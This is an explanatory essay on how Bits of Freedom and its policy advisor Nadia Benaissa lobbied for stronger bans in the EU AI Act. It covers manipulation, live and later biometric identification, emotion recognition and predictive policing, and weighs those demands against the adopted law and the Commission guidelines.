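# Nadia Benaissa and Bits of Freedom on the prohibitions in the EU AI Act

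## What Benaissa and Bits of Freedom asked for in 2021

Nadia Benaissa is a legal policy advisor at Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation founded in 2000 that works on privacy and freedom of communication. From 2021 to 2024 it lobbied on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Benaissa and her colleagues wanted the law to ban some uses of AI outright, and they objected from the start that the bans in the draft were not real bans. According to *AI Regulation*, a 2023 interview with Benaissa by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, Bits of Freedom lobbies on legislation, gives policy advice, raises public awareness and takes legal action. Asked what AI puts at risk, Benaissa first said that it can deepen existing social inequality. Her first example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority profiled parents and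 falsely accused them of fraud. Most of the parents were people of colour, Muslims or people on low incomes.

Bits of Freedom also belongs to Reclaim Your Face, a European movement against what its members call biometric mass surveillance, meaning the untargeted or arbitrarily targeted use of people's faces and other bodily data to watch them. Twenty-two organisations lead the movement, including Access Now, Privacy International and EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups. Its partners include Amnesty International and Football Supporters Europe. The movement called for a full ban on the practice in public spaces. The campaign itself claims some influence on the first draft of the AI Act, which banned some public facial recognition. Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, wrote in Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) that the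 draft showed lawmakers were already listening.

### The draft law and its path to adoption

The European Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, in four tiers, which the Dutch cabinet set out in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Fiche* (2021), its first assessment of the draft:

- Prohibited practices, whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable. Article 5 lists them.
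- High-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment, education, asylum, policing or public services, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Providers may sell these once they have shown that the system meets requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
- Systems that come with a duty of disclosure, such as chatbots and deepfakes.
- Everything else, for which the draft offered only voluntary codes of conduct.

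The AI Act bans some practices outright, while a company can make a high-risk system lawful by meeting the requirements. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal justified the bans by calling these practices particularly harmful and contrary to the Union's values. The draft of Article 5 banned four: manipulating people's behaviour, exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups, social scoring (rating people on their conduct or characteristics and treating them worse for it), and police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public space.

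Adoption took three years, and European Sources Online gives the main dates. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Their negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

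At the end of 2026, the bans apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet. Those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The letter to the ministries

On 4 June 2021, six weeks after the proposal, Benaissa and her colleague Lotte Houwing signed a three-page letter on behalf of Bits of Freedom. It went to the Dutch ministries of the Interior, of Justice and Security, and of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, which shared responsibility for the file. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), cited here by its subject line, offered points for the Dutch response to the proposal. The foreign minister had already sent the cabinet's first assessment to parliament on 31 May,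 but the cabinet was still working out much of its negotiating line in the autumn.

The case for bans is short enough to set out as an argument:

1. Some uses of AI pose such large risks to people and society that the possible benefits do not outweigh them.
2. Such uses call for the highest level of protection, which is a ban.
3. A ban with narrow wording and a wide range of exceptions does not give that protection, and the bans in Article 5 are of this kind.

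Benaissa and Houwing concluded that the law should ban manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public spaces "zonder mitsen of maren" (without ifs or buts).

They noted that they shared their starting point with the Commission, and nobody in this exchange denied that some uses of AI are bad enough to ban. The disagreement is over how much each ban should cover, and here the argument is missing a step, because some manipulation may be intolerable without all manipulation being so. The Commission could reply that its narrow wording covers exactly the cases where the risks outweigh the benefits. To justify an unconditional ban, one has to hold that every instance of the practice is intolerable, whatever its consequences. The letter does argue this way about social scoring, on the grounds that people in a free society should not have to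 fear that departing from a norm will decide how credible they seem.

The letter also conflates two ways of weakening a ban, through exceptions and through its definition. The ban on live biometric identification had exceptions that let the police use it for certain purposes. (Benaissa and Houwing had several other objections to that ban, including that it covered only identification.) The ban on manipulation had no such exceptions but was limited by its definition, which required harm.

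### Manipulation as the test case

The 2021 draft prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that applied subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour, if this harmed or was likely to harm someone's physical or mental health. A parallel ban protected people whose age or disability made them vulnerable, under the same condition. Bits of Freedom called this condition very problematic. Benaissa and Houwing wrote that it suggests manipulating people and abusing their vulnerabilities are not harmful in themselves and do not seriously infringe fundamental rights. They added that it places an unreasonable and unrealistic burden of proof on people who have less information than the other side and may also be vulnerable.

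Members of parliament for D66, a social-liberal party, raised much the same points with the cabinet that September. They asked whether the law should permit deception when nobody can show direct personal harm, and who has to prove that harm. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), the lower house's record of the exchange, contains the cabinet's answers of 15 October. The cabinet explained that a public authority enforces the ban and therefore has to prove the breach, but that it only has to show that harm is plausible, not that it occurred.

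That answers well the objection Benaissa and Houwing actually made, since a fine can follow without the victim having to prove anything. It does less to address the worry behind the objection, because subliminal techniques, by the cabinet's definition, influence people without their noticing, so few victims will complain. A regulator that investigates anyway still has to connect the technique to someone's behaviour, and the behaviour to likely harm.

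The cabinet hardly addressed the point of principle. It found the wording understandable and conceded that harm to society did not count in itself. It pointed to the Digital Services Act, another EU law then under negotiation, for the systemic risks of very large online platforms.

Other critics of the draft were content to keep the harm condition and widen it. In BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), the European consumer organisation asked for economic harm to count alongside physical and psychological harm, and for protection of more kinds of vulnerability. The final law came out much closer to BEUC than to Bits of Freedom. Under Article 5(1)(a), in the text that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2024, a system falls under the ban on manipulation only if it meets all of these conditions:

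- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- It causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Much of the final text is broader than the draft. Deceptive techniques now count even when people are aware of them. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities extends to a person's social or economic situation, and the preamble gives extreme poverty as an example. Under the preamble, harm also includes damage to financial interests and harm that builds up over time, and nobody needs to have intended it. But the harm condition stayed, and the harm must now be "significant". Common and legitimate commercial practices,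 for instance in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans are not binding, and the Bundesnetzagentur tells companies that Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment, which Benaissa and Houwing had wanted to rule out.

How much was lost depends on what one thinks is wrong with manipulation. If it is wrong because it bypasses a person's judgement, as the letter implies, the adopted ban leaves a large gap, because it allows a system to steer people into choices they would not have made as long as the harm is modest. The preamble itself describes manipulative techniques as subverting autonomy and free choice, so the lawmakers recognised this wrong and still chose to prohibit it only where it does significant harm. But without a harm condition, the ban would need another way to distinguish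 manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and the letter does not offer one.

An EU amendment of July 2026 later added to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban requires no proof of harm and treats the act as a wrong in itself, which is what Bits of Freedom had asked for with manipulation. It probably helped that an intimate image is far easier to define than manipulation. A provider whose system is not intended for such images can avoid liability by putting reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

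### Regulating by risk instead

The dispute over wording reflects a broader argument against relying on bans. The European Commission wanted the law to intervene only in concrete situations where concern is justified, or can reasonably be expected to be justified in the near future. It wanted to impose burdens only where a system is likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. In the Commission's view, anything more would needlessly hold back useful technology and make it more expensive.

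The Dutch cabinet supported the approach. In the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken assessment, it observed that legislation usually regulates conduct (as in the ban on discrimination), an activity (such as taking government decisions), certain outcomes, or what has to happen after damage, rather than a technology as such. The cabinet also found the draft bans unclear and open to several readings. By October it was telling the Tweede Kamer that any absolute ban must be specific, precise and well argued, and that exploiting people's vulnerabilities was often already a crime or otherwise unlawful.

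The remark about technology hardly weakens the letter's case, because the letter asked for bans on things that people do with AI. A ban on manipulation is a rule about conduct, much like the cabinet's own example of discrimination, which is normally unlawful even if the victim has not shown some further harm. The demand for precision is harder to meet. If a rule has no exceptions, a court or regulator cannot weigh the circumstances later, so the wording has to settle in advance exactly what is banned. Bits of Freedom proposed no wording in June 2021, but Benaissa told CIVICUS that it later helped other groups draft amendments.

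Benaissa and Houwing accepted that high-risk systems need stricter rules, and they did not reject the risk tiers. But they complained that the proposal covered little besides high-risk systems, which would create blind spots. They wrote that it did not address the large impact that a use outside the definition of high risk may have in practice, or the risks in the lower tiers that the law ought to limit or exclude.

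"Ignored" was a slight overstatement. The draft allowed the Commission to add systems to the high-risk list, but only in areas already listed, so it could not have added a harmful use in a new area. The draft also set disclosure duties for the lower tiers, though the cabinet itself wondered whether these were enough to prevent harm and human rights violations.

The most far-reaching demand in the letter is in a passage on transparency, separate from the four bans. The draft required that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. Bits of Freedom wanted both these organisations and the people affected to be able to check whether the output was correct and lawful. If the law could not secure this, Bits of Freedom said, organisations should not use AI in at least some of the decisions that affect people's lives. This conditional ban could reach much further than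 the bans in Article 5, into benefits, schooling and hiring.

The adopted law partly meets these demands. It gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that rely on high-risk systems, as a parliamentary committee noted in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing* (2026). The same committee warned that postponing the high-risk rules would also postpone effective protection of fundamental rights. Until December 2027, the gap in protection is therefore wider than the one Benaissa and Houwing described. A system that sifts job applicants or assesses benefit claims, and that Article 5 does not prohibit, does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight, although data protection law still applies to it.

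## Biometric surveillance: live identification, later identification and emotion recognition

The letter of June 2021 covered biometric surveillance at greater length than any of the other bans. Writing for Bits of Freedom (2021), Benaissa and Houwing welcomed the Commission's view that such surveillance can intrude so far on people's rights that a ban is necessary. But the draft banned only live remote biometric identification by the police in public space. Remote biometric identification means finding out who people are at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The drafters treated this ban differently from the rest. In slides from 2021 published by the Council of the European Union, the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring are labelled "absolute", and live identification is listed separately.

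### Four limits in the draft

Besides the exceptions, Benaissa and Houwing objected to four limits in the wording of the ban on live identification. Three of these limits remain in the adopted text, which the European Commission quotes and interprets in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

1. The draft covered only identification, and so left out other kinds of biometric surveillance. This is still true of the ban on live identification, but the final law adds separate bans on inferring emotions at work and in education, on inferring traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data, and on scraping faces from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases.
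2. The draft covered only "real-time" identification, and so does the final law.
3. The draft covered only law enforcement, although companies also use these systems on a large scale. The final law has the same limit.
4. The draft applied only if the user of the system did not know beforehand whether the person would be present. The letter called this wording imprecise and open to interpretation. The final definition drops it and asks instead whether the system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance.

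Before the fourth change, police who expected a particular suspect at a festival could have argued that the draft's ban did not apply to them. Under the final law, that expectation only helps them qualify for an exception. In the Commission's example, the police may not scan festival visitors in the hope of finding wanted criminals, but they may be allowed to look for one wanted drug trafficker whom they have reason to expect there.

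The AI Act's ban still leaves a gap because it covers only law enforcement. In a letter to the Dutch lower house in April 2022, Bits of Freedom (2022) asked for a ban on all biometric identification technology that could be used for mass surveillance in public space. Under the Commission's guidelines, a hotel that uses such technology to recognise VIP guests does not breach the Act's ban, nor does a shopping mall that uses it to look for shoplifters, unless the mall does so on behalf of the police.

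Such companies still have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which the Dutch regulator has used to stop a supermarket from scanning its customers. EDRi goes further in its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), which credits Houwing and Benaissa among its contributors, and argues that the AI Act's preamble confirms that all private use is already illegal. That reads too much into the preamble, which mentions only that national regulators have prohibited such uses before. The Commission also still examines them case by case.

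### How long is a delay?

In two sentences, the letter rejected the real-time limit as untenable because the difference between live and later identification can be anything from a month to a millisecond. Bits of Freedom developed the point in *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential*, a speech to the European Parliament in November 2022, which it published without naming the speaker. The speech used the example of a tennis match broadcast with a delay of fifty seconds. Viewers would call the broadcast live, while technologists could correctly say either that it is or that it isn't.

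The AI Act sets no dividing line between live and later identification. It defines real-time identification as identification without "significant delay" but does not define "significant". Short delays still count as real time, so that the police cannot evade the ban by waiting a moment. Borderline cases alone do not make the distinction untenable, since many workable rules, such as speed limits, divide a continuous scale, but a rule of this kind needs a dividing line.

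In its guidelines, the European Commission proposes that a delay should generally count as significant once the person has probably left the area the camera covers. This makes sense, because the police use live identification to act while the person is still there. Under this test, the fifty-second delay in the tennis example would probably not count as significant, since most people in a public square will still be there after fifty seconds.

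The drawback of the Commission's test is that the same delay can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. People leave a ticket barrier within a minute or two, but in a stadium the police might have to wait until the end of the match. The Commission also qualified its test with the words "at least", which leaves open whether a shorter delay could be significant. No court or regulator seems to have settled this. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans by early 2026, a year after they took effect.

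### Searches of the past

Bits of Freedom considers later identification at least as harmful as live identification, so a precise line between the two would not have satisfied it. In its April 2022 letter, it called it a common mistake to think that systems for later identification are less intrusive. They turn every ordinary camera into a potential facial recognition camera, which makes far more footage searchable. According to the November speech, a ban on live use alone could encourage the police and other camera operators to store even more footage.

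Stored footage can also reveal more about a person than live identification, because it can show where they have been over months or years, and with whom. In its February 2022 article *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need*, Bits of Freedom warned of the danger to whistleblowers and journalists' sources, and that someone could tamper with the images before the search. In the speech, it asked how many other demonstrations an arrested protester had attended in the past month.

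In the preamble, lawmakers gave two main reasons for treating live identification as worse than later identification. It can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling, and its immediate effects leave little opportunity to check or correct a result. The first reason applies just as well to stored footage, because people who know the police can search the recordings next month have much the same reason to stay away from a demonstration.

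The second reason is a good one. If live software flags the wrong passer-by, officers may stop that person within a minute, whereas a detective working from a recording has time to look for other evidence. According to EDRi, live systems piloted in London were right only about 19% of the time and were especially likely to misidentify black men. So live identification is probably worse for people the software misidentifies, while later identification is probably worse for people it identifies correctly.

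### The Commission's reply to the Dutch Senate

At the end of 2021, the Dutch Senate wrote to the European Commission with many of the same concerns. According to Bits of Freedom, the Commission replied that EU privacy law already banned the use of biometric data, but that the rules for law enforcement were looser and only some member states had set them out in legislation. The AI Act would therefore set the same rules for police forces throughout the EU. The Commission kept to a ban on live identification by the police.

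Bits of Freedom admitted that equal rules had some merit. But a complete ban would also have given every member state the same rules. The final law achieves little equality, because each member state decides whether to allow live identification, within the limits of the AI Act. EDRi foresees up to 27 different national laws.

The Commission also listed benefits of biometric technology, but those Bits of Freedom reports concern blind people, drivers and children, not the police. The Commission's later guidelines give a clearer case for police use. If someone has kidnapped a child and is moving the child by car, or if an attacker has killed twelve people at a Christmas market and fled to the station, police might find them in time by using live identification. These are good reasons for narrow exceptions to a live ban. Later identification needs a different defence, such as that a recording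 may be the only lead after a crime.

At the event where Bits of Freedom gave its speech, the German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn said that member states wanted these tools for what they called good causes, and that only Germany opposed this in the Council. Her remarks appear in *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, the MEP who moderated the event.

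### What CATCH shows

The main example in the speech was CATCH, a facial recognition database that the Dutch police launched in 2016. Bits of Freedom gave these figures:

- In December 2021 the criminal law database contained the faces of more than 1.5 million people.
- The police's migrant database contained another 6.5 million pictures.
- The police carried out around 1,000 searches a year.
- About 10% of the searches produced a match.

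That is roughly a hundred matches a year. Bits of Freedom said that the police could not show how much the matches had helped investigations, or whether they could have identified the same people by less intrusive means. It called this a textbook example of disproportionality.

The figures do not show that CATCH is useless, because the value of a match depends on the case. A hundred matches would be valuable if they solved murders with no other leads, but worth little if they identified shoplifters whom a local officer would have recognised anyway. The 10% figure does not measure accuracy either, since a search also fails when the person is not in the database, and a match may be wrong. But the police must justify the intrusion, and EU data protection law allows them to process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary. If they cannot show what CATCH contributes, they have not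 met that standard. This conclusion is still serious, though slightly weaker than the one Bits of Freedom drew.

The CATCH example also does not quite match the harm that Bits of Freedom feared most, which was the police tracing a known protester through months of street footage. The speech describes CATCH as a database of faces in which the police can look up someone they want to identify, and gives no instance of the Dutch police tracing a known person through footage.

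### The rules for live identification

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of live identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, but not the sale of such systems. The police may use it only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- To search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons.
- To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
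- To locate or identify someone suspected of an offence on a list of serious crimes, which includes murder, rape, drug trafficking and environmental crime. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law permitting live identification for one or more of these purposes. Elsewhere, the ban is complete. Member states may also adopt stricter rules. Each use needs authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, according to the European Commission's copy of *Recital 35* in the preamble. In urgent cases the police may start before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, according to the copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

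Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban prohibits the police from using live facial recognition to find a burglar, even if they have a good description and limit the search to one neighbourhood for one weekend. They also may not scan the crowd outside a football stadium against a general list of wanted people. But they may install cameras capable of facial recognition, even near places of worship and bars popular with LGBT+ people, as long as they do not use them for indiscriminate identification.

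Like campaigners, the Austrian government objected to the exceptions, calling them "too far-reaching" in a statement that EDRi quotes. EDRi also points out that, whatever the authorisation procedure, searching for one person involves scanning everyone who walks past.

### The lighter rules for later identification

The AI Act treats later ("post") identification as high-risk but does not ban it. Article 26(10), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the conditions for police use. Each use must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific criminal offence, but the offence can be of any kind, however minor. When the police search for a suspect or a convicted person, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it if its decision is binding and open to judicial review.

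The police need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This probably exempts many CATCH searches. Tracing a known suspect through old footage, the kind of search that worried Bits of Freedom most, does require authorisation.

Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker* reported Hahn's complaint in January 2024 that the power to search recordings without court approval was not part of the December deal and had appeared in the text afterwards.

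If the authority refuses permission, the police must stop the search and delete the data linked to it. They may not use later identification in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, a threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a missing person. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. According to the preamble, as published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, nobody should use these rules to get around the ban on live identification, and searches should be limited in place and time.

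None of this applies yet. After the July 2026 postponement, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems of this kind. CATCH may have longer. Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, writes that high-risk systems already in use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then.

Article 26(10) does not require a new national law for later identification, unlike Article 5, which requires one for live identification. It only allows member states to adopt stricter rules. It therefore does not support EDRi's 2024 argument that later identification by the police was in effect banned until member states updated their laws. For now, the limits on later identification come from data protection law and national law.

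### One face, three searches

One example in the European Commission's guidelines closely resembles that of the protester in the Bits of Freedom speech. The police want to identify someone who organised a street protest without notifying the authorities, an offence in that country punishable by up to six months in prison. Suppose a street camera films the organiser at two in the afternoon.

- If the police compare her face with a database as she walks past, they breach the ban. Her offence is not on the list of serious crimes, so no authority can permit the search.
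- If they run the search at three o'clock, the result depends on where she is likely to be. While the protest continues and she is probably still in the street, the search may well count as live. Once the crowd has gone home, it counts as later identification.
- If they run it three months later, the AI Act does not ban it. From December 2027, a new system will need authorisation if the police are searching for her as a known suspect, but generally not if they are using the footage to find out who the organiser was.

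The police could, however, get permission to search live for an armed robber if national law allowed it and the other conditions were met. The strict limits on live identification therefore matter most for people suspected of minor offences, whom the police can still look for in recordings.

The protester may have a remedy under other laws. The Commission doubts that the later search would be strictly necessary, as data protection law requires. It based the example on *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found both live and retrospective facial recognition disproportionate because the protest had posed no risk to public order or transport safety. But such a remedy depends on how a court weighs the circumstances, and Bits of Freedom wanted a ban so that protesters would not have to rely on a court's judgment.

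### Emotion recognition

A ban on identification does not cover systems that analyse people without identifying them. The main example is emotion recognition, which infers people's emotions or intentions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. The 2021 proposal did not ban it, as the summary in *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) confirms.

In its reply to the Dutch Senate, the Commission suggested that emotion recognition could help blind and neurodivergent people. It also mentioned systems that warn drivers who are falling asleep and others that check the age of children playing games. Bits of Freedom called the idea noble but objected that such applications were full of errors and recognised the faces of people of colour poorly or not at all. It added that there was no credible scientific basis for reading emotions from a face, and that people from different cultures express emotions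 differently.

Only the first of the Commission's examples is about emotions. The final law excludes physical states such as fatigue from its definition of emotion recognition, and estimating a child's age isn't emotion recognition either. Even a complete ban on emotion recognition would therefore have allowed the alarm for drowsy drivers.

Lawmakers largely accepted the scientific objection. The preamble refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and notes that expressions of emotion vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. But an objection based on errors becomes weaker if the software improves. At the November 2022 event, the German Social Democrat MEP Birgit Sippel said that biometric surveillance would be unacceptable even if it made no errors, according to Patrick Breyer's press release.

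Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the exception narrowly and the ban broadly, so the ban also protects job applicants and prospective students. An employer may not use such a system to detect stress, burnout or depression among staff in general, but may measure stress or lack of concentration where it would create a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. Helping an employee or student with autism counts as a medical reason, so the exception preserves much of the benefit the Commission had described to the Senate.

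Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. Elsewhere it is high-risk but legal, so a call centre may monitor its customers for anger but not its employees. The ban is justified on the grounds that employees and students are in a weak position towards those who monitor them. They are, but people dealing with the police are often in a weaker one, and the software is no more reliable in a police station than in an office. If unequal power and unreliable software are the reasons for the ban, it is hard to see why it is limited to work and education.

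The guidelines give the example of police who screen the emotions of football fans in a stadium. When the system detects possible aggression, it starts live facial recognition to find known hooligans. The Commission considers the facial recognition prohibited and the emotion screening allowed.

The fans may not know about it. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, and the law firm COBALT confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But EDRi notes that the duty does not cover law enforcement, and the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

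## Predictive policing and social scoring

In her 2023 interview with CIVICUS, Benaissa cited the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's "Top400" crime prevention programme, two Dutch cases in which the authorities used data to pick out people as likely offenders. The AI Act now bans some of these practices, in Article 5(1)(d) on software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime and Article 5(1)(c) on social scoring. The 2021 draft treated crime prediction as high-risk but legal, and banned social scoring only by public authorities.

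### How the two Dutch systems chose people

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to look for childcare benefit fraud, as Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom (2025) wrote in a joint submission to the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials used the scores to choose which ones to check more closely. According to *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, an article about the benefits scandal, the model was quicker to mark people without Dutch nationality as potential fraudsters. EDRi's *We want more than “symbolic” gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms* (2021), a guest article by Bits of Freedom, puts the number of families wrongly accused at more than 26,000. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. When the guest article appeared, two months before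 the Commission proposed the AI Act, Bits of Freedom was already urging the government to ban such algorithms.

It is debatable how much of the harm AI caused. The score determined whose file an official opened, but officials investigated the parents, suspended their benefits and demanded the money back. Amnesty and Bits of Freedom themselves write that the tax authority looked for fraudsters in various discriminatory ways, with or without automated profiles. A ban on the model would have changed which parents came under investigation, but not how harshly officials treated them.

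Benaissa described Top400 as using profiling to pick out the 400 young people, some of them minors, who seem most likely to offend. She said it disproportionately affects children of colour and children from lower classes because it concentrates on low-income and migrant neighbourhoods. According to the joint submission, the criteria included having changed primary school at least three times and being suspected, without factual evidence, of involvement in crime.

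Benaissa called both systems AI tools. This is doubtful for Top400, because an official could count a child's changes of school by hand. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a plain checklist would fall outside the law.

### Records of past selection

Bits of Freedom objects to such systems mainly because of their data. In a June 2023 paper that lists Benaissa as the contact, Bits of Freedom (2023) wrote that data sometimes reflect serious social problems, and that feeding them into a system without explanation makes those problems worse. One example it gave was crime figures that over-represent migrant groups. Benaissa made a similar point to Prins (2026) in December 2026. In *Nadia Benaissa (Bits of Freedom): 'Algoritmes versterken vooroordelen'*, she said that the data come from a society with many entrenched problems, so it is logical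 that these show up in the results.

Suppose that 10% of young people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence each year, and that the police check 200 young people in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second. They record 20 offenders in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. If the police then divide next year's 300 checks in the same proportion, they will again record 20 and 10 offenders, and the prediction will seem to have come true.

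The example works only because the model counts offenders without accounting for how many people the police checked. With that correction, it would calculate a rate of 10% in both places. A benefits office that logs every check could make the correction fairly easily. The police would find it much harder, because they would need a record of everyone they had watched without finding anything. The correction also wouldn't remove bias from later stages. Amnesty and Bits of Freedom point out that differences in people's criminal records partly reflect unequal treatment in arrests, prosecutions and trials.

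People also find it hard to contest a risk score. Benaissa said that many victims struggled to prove the systems' errors and biases. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission that the Dutch government set up partly because of the childcare scandal, adds that people often do not know that the government is profiling them, or by which criteria. Telling them would only partly solve the problem. Someone accused of a burglary can produce an alibi, but a boy on the Top400 list can't undo his changes of school, and evidence about his own conduct can't settle whether children who change schools offend more often.

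### From a full ban to Article 5(1)(d)

In 2022 Bits of Freedom co-signed a statement by about fifty organisations, led by the legal charity Fair Trials and EDRi. Fair Trials' *AI Act* sets out their demand to ban all predictive and profiling AI in policing and criminal justice, whether it rates people or places. Besides discrimination, the signatories cited the presumption of innocence, because people can suffer serious consequences before they have carried out the alleged act.

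In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a broader ban than the one that survived the negotiations. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* called the result a "small victory". Under Article 5(1)(d), a system falls under the ban only if it meets these conditions:

1. It assesses individuals. Systems that predict where crime will happen remain legal. The preamble also exempts software that looks for financial fraud by companies on the basis of suspicious transactions, or that helps customs officers find drugs.
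2. It assesses or predicts the risk that the person will commit a criminal offence. A system that looks only for honest mistakes in benefit claims does not do this.
3. It does so "solely" by profiling the person, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, or by assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples include nationality, place of residence, number of children and type of car.
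4. It does not merely support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. For this exemption to apply, the human assessment must already rest on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

The first condition left the Dutch police's best-known prediction system outside the ban. For more than ten years, the Criminaliteits Anticipatie Systeem (CAS) predicted where and when burglaries and robberies would take place. The police stopped using it at the end of 2025, according to Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026), but Article 5(1)(d) did not oblige them to. The feedback in the example of the two neighbourhoods works just as well with a map as with a list of names, so the case for banning the list and allowing the map has to rest on the presumption of innocence. A map does not single out any particular person as a suspect, although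 the people who live in the marked streets will meet the police more often.

The word "solely" may exclude even more systems from the ban. According to the joint submission, the Commission's guidelines give several examples of systems outside the ban that estimate the risk of reoffending, for decisions on pre-trial detention or early release. The Dutch police used a tool for estimating this risk, RTI-Geweld, from 2014 until 2023, when they abandoned it after critical press coverage. Until 2017, it gave higher scores to people with a specific migration background. Such tools also use data on past offences, so a similar one might fall outside Article 5(1)(d) even if it scored people by their origins, though discrimination law would still apply.

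### The case for keeping risk profiles

Authorities cannot check everyone, and they argue that a profile helps them use their limited staff well. Suppose 2% of benefit claims are wrong and an office can check 1,000 of them. A random selection would find about twenty wrong claims. If a profile doubled the hit rate, the office would find about forty and bother twenty fewer people whose claims were correct.

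The AP has accepted some use of such profiles under the GDPR. In the 2024–25 session, the government told the Tweede Kamer that, according to the AP, an authority needs no specific legal basis for automated risk selection if it uses the result only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information. Among other conditions, any consequences for the person must follow from meaningful human handling of the case. This advice concerns the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so it does not settle what Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits.

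The benefit in the example depends on the profile doubling the hit rate. The Staatscommissie found that authorities often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks, and van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports strikingly little evidence that it is effective. An office that checks only the people its profile selects cannot tell whether the profile improves the hit rate, because it never learns how common wrong claims are among everyone else. It would also need to check a random sample.

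Even an effective profile can be unfair. The 960 people in the example who have to answer questions about a correct claim may come largely from the same few groups, and other authorities may be selecting them too. The Staatscommissie therefore prefers random checks, or checks on everyone. On the figures above, an office that replaced an effective profile with random checks would find twenty fewer wrong claims in every thousand checks. That loss seems acceptable to avoid singling out the same people again and again.

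### The April 2025 submission

On 2 April 2025, two months after the bans took effect, Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom responded to the AP's call for input on Article 5(1)(d). They objected to the call's references to "imaginary" AI systems, since Dutch authorities had been using discriminatory risk profiles for years. They also wanted the user of a system to bear the burden of proving that it is lawful. Most of the submission concerns how the AP should interpret the ban.

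Amnesty and Bits of Freedom asked it to treat reasonable suspicion as the threshold. Under their proposal, the police could subject people to risk profiling only if they had an objective, concrete and individual suspicion against them, and vaguer "signals" would not count as objective and verifiable facts. The preamble supports this by explicitly mentioning reasonable suspicion. The threshold would leave little use for many of these tools, because their purpose is to find people whom the police do not yet suspect.

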